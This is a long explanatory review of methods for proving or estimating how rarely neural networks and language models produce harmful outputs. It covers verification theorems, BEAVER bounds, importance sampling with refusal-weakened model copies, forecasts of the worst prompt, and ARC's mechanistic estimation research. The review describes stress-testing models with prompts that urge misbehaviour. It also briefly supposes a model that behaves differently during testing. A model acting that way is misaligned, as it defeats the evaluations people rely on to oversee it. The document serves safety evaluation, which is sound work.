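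The other half is supposed to hold even if P equals NP, but Agarwal applies it to all verifiers when the argument works only for those that never look at the weights. Agarwal reasons that a quick verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and a safe and an unsafe system might agree on all of them. The example is a system with one weight, *θ*, which outputs 1 whenever its input is above *θ* and counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Systems with *θ* = 0.04 and *θ* = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so testing other inputs can't distinguish them. But a verifier that reads the weight can compare it with 0.05. If P equalled NP, a quick, sound and complete verifier would exist for the ReLU problem that Katz and colleagues studied.

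Agarwal's experiment has the same weakness. Interval bounds proved a property of a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs on up to 49 per cent of the intended region, but failed on boxes covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem, but it shows only that interval bounds are loose. 32 ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each one, so a complete verifier could check them all almost instantly and either prove the property or find a counterexample. Agarwal still gives good practical advice, which is that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which of the three properties they have given up and which inputs the claim leaves out.

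Two papers by Jasper Yao overreach further. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments for impossibility. One shows that proving a system perfectly safe is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution, which agrees with earlier work. Another claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being safe. A single neuron that computes ReLU(*wx* + *b*) for *x* between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. If it counts as safe when its output is always positive, then every *w* and *b* between 1 and 2 is safe, and these pairs fill a square of area 1. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold of a 1 per cent hazard, which also counts against the claim.

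Yao also claims that the computational barrier covers aviation's target of one failure in a billion. But by the paper's formula, the barrier applies only to error rates below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as systems become more expressive. If the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, one in a billion is far above it. As systems become more expressive, the aviation target therefore falls further outside the theorem's range, the opposite of what Yao claims.

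Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI system will seek out rare cases where safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs, but NP-completeness concerns the networks that are hardest to verify. An attacker who searches for a harmful prompt doesn't make the network harder to verify, unless the attacker also helped build it.

The clearest error is in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025). Neural networks are universal approximators, which means that for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, some network approximates it as closely as desired. Some of these functions have catastrophic failures, and Yao wrongly concludes that every useful network must have them too. A property of some networks need not hold for all of them. Bollig's first network belongs to the same class, and it provably always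 outputs the larger of its two inputs. Yao also counts the points where a ReLU switches on or off as catastrophes, although the output doesn't jump there.

Huge numbers of cases rule out exhaustive testing, but they don't necessarily rule out proof. The train controller's proof, for example, covers infinitely many starting positions and speeds. Scale alone therefore doesn't justify calling alignment "a fool's errand", as an opinion piece in Scientific American does, using chess as its example.

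### Building systems that can be checked

Großmann reviews many of these theorems and agrees that they concern worst cases and don't make every system or property hard to verify. Großmann still considers worst-case analysis appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants one procedure that works on any model a company might submit, but a hospital with a single diagnostic network needs a proof only for that network.

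Designers can also choose a system that is easier to verify. Melo and colleagues propose starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Suppose a network must output a probability. Engineers could try to prove that its output always lies between 0 and 1, or add a final step that replaces any negative number with 0 and any number above 1 with 1. The added step guarantees the range for every network that finishes its calculation, and the proof takes one line.

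They recommend that agents have a guaranteed stopping point and a number of possible states closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Checking even 2⁸⁰ states would take a million computers about 38 years if each checked a billion states a second. They acknowledge that a system that always stops may still be unsafe, because guaranteed stopping only makes it possible in principle to determine whether the system is safe.

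This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because such a model is useful only if it accepts almost any text and can produce almost any reply. A designer can put a small, verified component between the model and the outside world, although *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines limits on such filters. The charity could then prove that its agent never attaches the donor file to an email, but it would still have to estimate how often the agent describes the surgeon.

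## Can the chance of a rare harmful output be bounded?

The charity can't prove that its agent will never describe the surgeon, but it may be able to limit how often that happens. For a widely used model, the limit has to be very low, because a harmful response with a one-in-a-million chance will occur about a thousand times in a billion similar requests.

Ordinary tests easily miss rare harmful responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. They used no special wording to get around the refusals. For each request, they generated one response by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 10,000 responses at random from the model's output distribution. They used another model to classify which responses were harmful.

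| Model | Harmful answer in the single response | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column probably includes some false alarms. If the judge flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, it would raise at least one false alarm for about 63 per cent of requests. Even so, a developer can learn very little from one response per request about the tail risk, the chance of outcomes too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

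### Adding up the responses to one prompt

The 3/*n* rule also works for repeated responses to a single prompt. Someone who can see the model's token probabilities can get limits that don't depend on random sampling, because the probability of any particular response is the product of its token probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier built on this idea.

BEAVER grows a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty one, and repeats two steps:

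1. It picks the most probable response in the tree that is still unresolved.
2. If that response is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once on it and adds every possible next token as a new branch. If it is complete, the oracle classifies it as acceptable or as a violation.

At any moment, the chance of an acceptable response lies between two limits:

lower limit = total probability of responses confirmed acceptable

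upper limit = 1 − total probability of confirmed violations

Suppose a stranger asks the charity's agent who paid for the village hall roof. To keep the example short, treat each word as one token:

| Step | Result | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the empty response | "Sorry" 0.75, "Mrs" 0.10, many unlikely openings 0.15 in total | 0 | 1 |
| Expand "Sorry" | The response ends there 0.70, or continues in various ways 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
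| Check the complete response "Sorry" | Acceptable | 0.70 | 1 |
| Expand "Mrs" | "Mrs Hill" 0.05, various other names 0.05 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Check "Mrs Hill" | Violation | 0.70 | 0.95 |

BEAVER can classify "Mrs Hill" as a violation before the response is finished because nothing the agent adds can undo the disclosure. The confirmed violations have a total probability of 0.05 and the unresolved responses 0.25, so the chance of a leak is between 0.05 and 0.30. The charity could reject the agent without resolving the remaining responses.

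The limits are sound at every step because each possible response either has already been classified or begins with an unresolved partial response. BEAVER also expands partial responses in the best available order. To resolve everything above a chosen probability, called the tolerance, any verifier of this kind must expand every partial response above it, and BEAVER expands no others.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters (weights and biases). They set three tasks: completing email addresses from a leaked collection, continuing computer code just before an insecure line, and finishing sentences likely to turn toxic. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the chance of a violation was above 10 per cent, and safe if it proved that the chance was at most 10 per cent. These are the results for 300 prompts per task:

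| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The prompts included instructions urging the model to misbehave, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use.

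The comparison method sampled whole responses and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than this method did, 7.6 times as many for toxic text and 1.2 times as many for code. For email addresses, the two methods agreed almost exactly, but BEAVER needed only about a thirteenth as many model runs.

The 7.6 figure exaggerates BEAVER's advantage over everyday testing, because the comparison method also had to give limits that are certain. A tester who accepts 95 per cent confidence needs only about 30 responses, all clean, to support a limit of 10 per cent on the chance of a harmful one. At 32 tokens each, those responses take 960 runs of the model, while BEAVER averages 538 on toxic text. Unlike everyday testing, BEAVER gives a limit that is certain and the same each time anyone repeats the check.

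### What stays unresolved

BEAVER's guarantee covers one prompt and one oracle. It also assumes the program draws tokens directly from the model's probabilities, but many services adjust those probabilities first. Wadhwa and colleagues cut responses off at 16 or 32 tokens and treated the shortened text as complete, so they did not count harm that would have come later.

Longer answers would be much harder to bound, because there are so many ways to word them. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely options at each of 20 steps. It can then give about a million responses, each with a chance of about one in a million. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop after 1,023 runs without having reached any complete response. Its lower and upper limits could still be 0 and 1, even if every possible response were a refusal.

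Wadhwa and colleagues measured the cost of going further with Qwen3-4B on toxic text:

| Tolerance | Average runs of the model per prompt | Average probability left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

To certify that violations are rarer than one in a million, BEAVER would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unresolved. If every further step cut the remainder by a fifth, as the last one did, this would take more than 50 steps, each needing about seven times as much computation as the one before. For an answer of any length, three million random samples with no violations would support the same limit using far less computation, though with 95 per cent confidence rather than certainty.

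Limits can be tighter for short answers with few plausible wordings. On the email task, BEAVER needed about 19 runs per prompt, and for each model it left an average of at most 4.3 per cent of the probability unresolved. If the charity's agent had to decide whether to attach a file by producing a single "yes" or "no" token, one run would give the exact probability of each for that prompt. Designers who want tight limits can therefore have the system make its most dangerous decisions in this form.

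Showing that a model is dangerous is easier than showing that it is safe. A tester who finds harmful responses with a total probability of one in a million has proved that the risk is at least that high, however little of the tree of possible responses they have explored. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a method that searches where the model's internal activity suggests harm is likely. If that activity is a poor guide, the search is slower but the lower bound still holds. The method can't certify a prompt as safe, because it puts no upper limit on the probability of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of it on 50 prompts per task and found that it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did. On toxic text with Gemma-3-12B, for example, it certified 20 and BEAVER certified 47.

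### Estimating with a less safe copy

A tester who can accept an estimate instead of a limit can measure much rarer events. Importance sampling draws responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of response *x* under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the copy. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the oracle finds *x* harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is the average, over all the responses drawn, of

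*h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

For example, suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws and the copy gives one once in ten. Each harmful response drawn from the copy then counts as 0.001. About 50 of 500 draws from the copy will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred draws from the original would contain no harmful response 95 per cent of the time.

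Angell and colleagues made their copies by partly removing the internal signal associated with refusing. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. They checked the results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. That is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities, so their smallest estimates, which go as low as five in a trillion, should not be relied on.

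The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the copy rarely produces some kind of harmful response. Suppose the original also produces a second kind of harmful response once in 10,000 times, but the copy produces it only once in 100,000. In 500 draws it will almost certainly not appear, and the estimate will be half the true figure, with nothing in the sample to show the error. If it does appear, that one response counts as 10, because the original is ten times as likely to produce it, and the estimate will be about a hundred times too high.

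*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this problem by training the copy. One part of the training makes the event more likely, while another restrains the copy when a few responses start to dominate the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had established independently, some as low as one in a billion. For simple events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training.

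With 128 responses per estimate, 95 per cent of estimates for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An event with a true chance of one in 100 million might therefore be estimated at anywhere from one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. That is precise enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but the larger of the two test models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the tests looked for a particular token, which is much easier to recognise than harmful advice.

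Other methods don't use an altered copy of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but regularly shift effort towards partial responses that seem to be leading to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly makes small changes to responses, guided by a score. In tests by Yang and colleagues, that approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

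### From one prompt to many

A low estimate for one prompt may not hold even for a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19 per cent for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

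Developers therefore also need to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the many that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small test set using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate rare floods. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *p* of a harmful response and convert it to a score

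*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a simple pattern. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, then among the highest scores

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is then

−(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

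Suppose the line passes through *p* = 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and *p* = 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Then *a* is about −5.7 and *b* is about −19.5. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4 between 100 prompts and 1,000, and under the formula it is multiplied by two-thirds again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore about 0.2 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5 per cent for the worst in a million. The forecast can thus indicate a serious problem even when none of the 1,000 test prompts produced a harmful response.

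No single prompt has to be very risky for trouble to occur. If users send *n* prompts with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

With a million prompts at one in a million each, this is 63 per cent.

In the main tests, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast *p* for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts were requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, and *p* was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave a forecast that was too low 72 per cent of the time.

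The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The average absolute error stayed below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were so small. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any response that contained a key term as a success. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

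These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, but forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

The forecast can fail even without distribution shift. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that nearly always causes a leak. A test set of 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of containing one, so the forecast will usually be based only on the other prompts. Yet a million prompts from users will include about ten of the dangerous kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested eleven models on real users' toxic prompts, counting a response as a failure if it began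 with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

One proposal is to change the model so that the forecast works. The method repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test group and a large group that stands for later use, then trains the model to reduce the error in forecasting the large group's risk from the small one. The training blocks changes that would improve the forecast by making a prompt riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst risk. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it probably can't help much with an attack if nobody has collected examples of it.

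Angell and colleagues made a more cautious prediction. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of measured prompts whose risk is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

They measured 30 per cent of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the risk among the rest. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts would have been very similar to measured ones. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any risk above the highest one measured, so it can't predict a worse prompt than any in the test set.

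### Guarantees and extrapolations

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes or extrapolates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random samples | For one prompt, an upper limit on harm at a stated confidence | Independent draws from an unchanged model |
| BEAVER | For one prompt, certain lower and upper limits | Nothing about unresolved responses, so the limits may be far apart |
| Nazeri and colleagues | For one prompt, a certain lower limit on harm | Nothing, but there is no upper limit |
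| Importance sampling | For one prompt, an estimate that is correct on average | The altered copy produces every important kind of harm often enough |
| Extreme-value forecast | No limit | The line continues beyond the test set, and future prompts resemble the test prompts |

The table is based on the assumption that the oracle's verdicts are correct, so even BEAVER's limits are certain only for harm that the oracle detects. Estimates made from a network's weights and activations, as in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), also depend on how the event is defined.

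The charity could use these methods for different decisions. One confirmed leak with a probability of 5 per cent is enough to reject a version of the agent, and no later evidence can overturn it. If the charity finds no leak, it can sample the most common prompts heavily and use a forecast to decide how many of the agent's messages staff should read before they go out. It shouldn't use the forecast to justify letting the agent deal with a fraudster unsupervised.

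## Does understanding a network's internals give better bounds?

A forecast based only on a network's outputs can miss kinds of failure that never appear in the sample. White-box methods also use the network's weights and internal activity, so they could in principle reveal a failure that nobody has observed. Standard verifiers use the weights too, but they don't rely on an understanding of how the network works and may have to check a huge number of cases. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from the trained weights what procedure a network carries out. Knowing that procedure might let them prove a bound with far fewer cases, or estimate the chance of a rare failure without waiting for one to occur.

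Both approaches have worked on very small or untrained networks. Neither is close to working on a large language model.

### Shorter proofs for a tiny transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove lower limits on a transformer's accuracy using as little computation as possible. The transformer, which is far smaller than any in practical use, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points and sought a limit for each. On average, the copies were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences.

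A transformer's attention step takes a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text. In these copies, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 49, the number 50 gets about 77 per cent of the weight, 49 gets nearly all the rest, and 12 and 7 get almost none. The network then mostly copies the heavily weighted numbers to its output, so 50 gets the highest score.

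Someone could still run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences without understanding its internals. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but each number added to the sequence would multiply the work by at least 64.

A second proof uses the averaging that attention performs. For example, some sequences end in 49 and have 50 as their largest number. If the network is right on all of these that contain only 50, 49 and 12, and on all that contain only 50, 49 and 7, then it must also be right on those that contain all four numbers. Gross and colleagues therefore needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. They called this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

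The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. A number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, so a proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst member of that group each time.

| Proof | Operations | Quantities left unexplained | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | about 1 billion | 99.92% |
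| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | about 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | about 8,000 | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last row shows how understanding a network can improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose the network's safety margin is *f* + *g*, where *f* = 10*y*, *g* = −10*y* + *z*, *y* is 0 or 1, and *z* is −1 or 1. The margin equals *z*, so it is never below −1. Minimising *f* and *g* separately is quick but gives a bound of −11, because it uses *y* = 0 for *f* and *y* = 1 for *g*. A researcher who knows that *g* depends mainly on *y* can move the −10*y* into the first part, where it cancels, and get the true minimum of −1.

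Gross and colleagues proved that each calculation gives a valid lower limit for any weights of this design, so even a badly mistaken account of the network would have produced a low limit, not a false one. Some of the 102 proof strategies they tried rely on treating the attention weights as a single simple pattern, and these gave better limits for the copies that were closer to that pattern.

### Errors that might add up

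No account of a trained network is exact. In the 151 copies, the main pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so leaving out everything else causes only a small error. But the network computes this pattern by multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). To save more computation, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately, which left small errors with no structure they could describe. They had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

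For example, suppose a calculation contains 1,000 errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the total will usually be about 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel, and in a network with many layers this allowance can grow at each layer.

Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability alone would not make worst-case proofs practical for large networks. One alternative they suggested was to replace the worst case with a typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has gone in that direction and now concentrates on estimates.

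### Estimates from structure

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the appeal of understanding a network's internals with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions are all true. Suppose each is true for one input in a million, and someone who understands the network can see that the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. A tester who only ran the network would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, but could estimate the three separate probabilities with about three million.

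The conditions might not be independent, however. If one letter in ten million causes all three at once, perhaps because a fraudster wrote it to do so, the true chance is at least one in 10⁷, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 100 billion. Separate tests of the three conditions might easily miss this. Such an estimate is therefore not a bound, because its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the account of the network behind it.

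### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned the general problem into something researchers could test. Low-probability estimation starts with a model *M*, a precisely stated distribution of inputs *x*, and a check *C* that returns 1 for the outputs of interest. The task is to estimate

P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1)

when this is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. The randomness comes from the prompt, because the model always gives its most probable token.

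Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They picked tokens that the model produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. Each method could use the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples. They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs. That many runs would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so the figures for the rarest tokens are rough.

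They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** here alters the distribution of prompts instead of the model. One version changes the probability of each token in the prompt separately. The other moves through possible prompts by changing one token at a time.
- **Activation extrapolation** looks at the internal numbers that the model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. The main version splits each list of numbers into two parts and recombines the parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the rare token requires an unusual value in both parts, the artificial cases may include that combination even though no real one did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

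Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. However, importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that produces the token, and it returns an estimate of zero if it finds none. Activation extrapolation does not need such a prompt, so Wu and Hilton still considered it worth developing.

The comparison depends on how researchers score the estimates. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, Wu and Hilton's score is

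*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The score can't be computed when *q* is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application.

In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It also introduced a method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare steps, much as nine successive one-in-ten chances make one in a billion. When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on two of three small transformers and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates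 counted for much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. For the charity, a score that penalises underestimates more is probably more relevant, because an underestimate might let a leak through, while an overestimate might mean that staff read more messages than necessary.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's current research rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which concerns "mechanistic" estimators. These estimate a network's behaviour from its structure, without assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

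Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 trial runs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information would still assume an average of 0 for the unchecked inputs, and so give 0.0001. This rule is sensible for a model that might behave differently during testing, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network. If the network always outputs 1, there should be a reason in its structure, and the estimator may give 1 once someone supplies that reason.

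In simplified form, the principle is that for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator, and for every set of weights there is an explanation of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter, such that for any number *N*:

- the estimator takes about as long as *N* runs of the network, or less
- its average squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by *N*, which is what *N* random samples would achieve.

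The explanation could simply state the answer. The full version prevents this by splitting each input into two parts. The estimator receives a random first part and must give the average output over all possible second parts. A short explanation can't list the answer for every possible first part.

An algorithm has to be able to use the explanation, but a person doesn't have to understand it, so it could be as large and obscure as the network. Someone still has to find it, so the Alignment Research Center also proposes a version in which a second program builds the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training does.

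Nobody has proved the principle, and "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. ARC's main argument is that a systematic departure from what a simple calculation predicts must have a cause, which an explanation can identify. With *N* samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC had hoped that mechanistic estimators could always do slightly better than sampling, so that the corresponding sum would be finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported in December that this works for several problems, including random logic puzzles. They also reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the general claim by finding a counterexample. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires estimators to match sampling.

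### Averages without running the network

The clearest success so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied how to find the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a stack of layers in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Each number in the network's input is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

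For a single ReLU, a formula gives the answer. If the sum that reaches it is normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its average output is

*μ*Φ(*μ*/*σ*) + *σφ*(*μ*/*σ*)

where Φ is the normal probability used in randomised smoothing and *φ*(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*. With *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, the average is 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

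After the first layer, the outputs are no longer normally distributed, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. But each neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of them with random weights, and a sum of many nearly independent quantities is close to normal. Wu and colleagues track the remaining departure from a normal distribution with cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

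Cumulant propagation starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, through to the output. It never runs the network on an input. If it tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *n* neurons in each layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as *n* grows. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a certain class of neuron functions, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*, at least when the required error is small enough.

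They then tested ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers (those between the input and the output), the method needed about a thousandth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy. With four, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

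The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is almost useless for probabilities well below one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities of about one in 570,000.

### Why training makes it harder

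Random weights make estimation easier because they rarely create elaborate relationships between neurons. Most pairs of neurons are only weakly correlated, and relationships among larger groups are weaker still, so an estimator can safely ignore nearly all of them. But training can create elaborate relationships. For example, a trained network might contain 20 neurons that are all active together only when a letter includes a particular password. The means and covariances would barely reflect this, and a calculation that stopped at fourth-order cumulants could miss it completely.

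The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because all training starts from random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, to identify which higher-order relationships the estimator should track. ARC has not yet worked out how to do this.

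Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has studied most are trained to read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, as input. It effectively compares *a*₀*x*₀ with *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different positive values in each of six regions. In four regions the answer is always right. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. A geometric calculation gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the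 same precision.

A larger network, with 432 parameters in 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has too many regions to check one by one. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and others compute the largest with a different number left out. The researchers used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not untangle the dense connections of most of the other 11 neurons, and they had no way of dealing with the errors in their approximations.

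As a result, they could not estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could by running it. Running it on a sample of 10,000 random lists measures its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. ARC says it would consider matching sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough". A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 160 million times larger than this network.

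### A contest with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to improve the methods for random networks in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Contestants submit a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The organisers, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd, limit how much arithmetic each program may do. They allow any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best programs to avoid sampling entirely.

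The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. By contrast, the best methods in this phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, partly explains why. The gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32, because each layer adds a small error to the estimated means and later layers pass it on without shrinking it.

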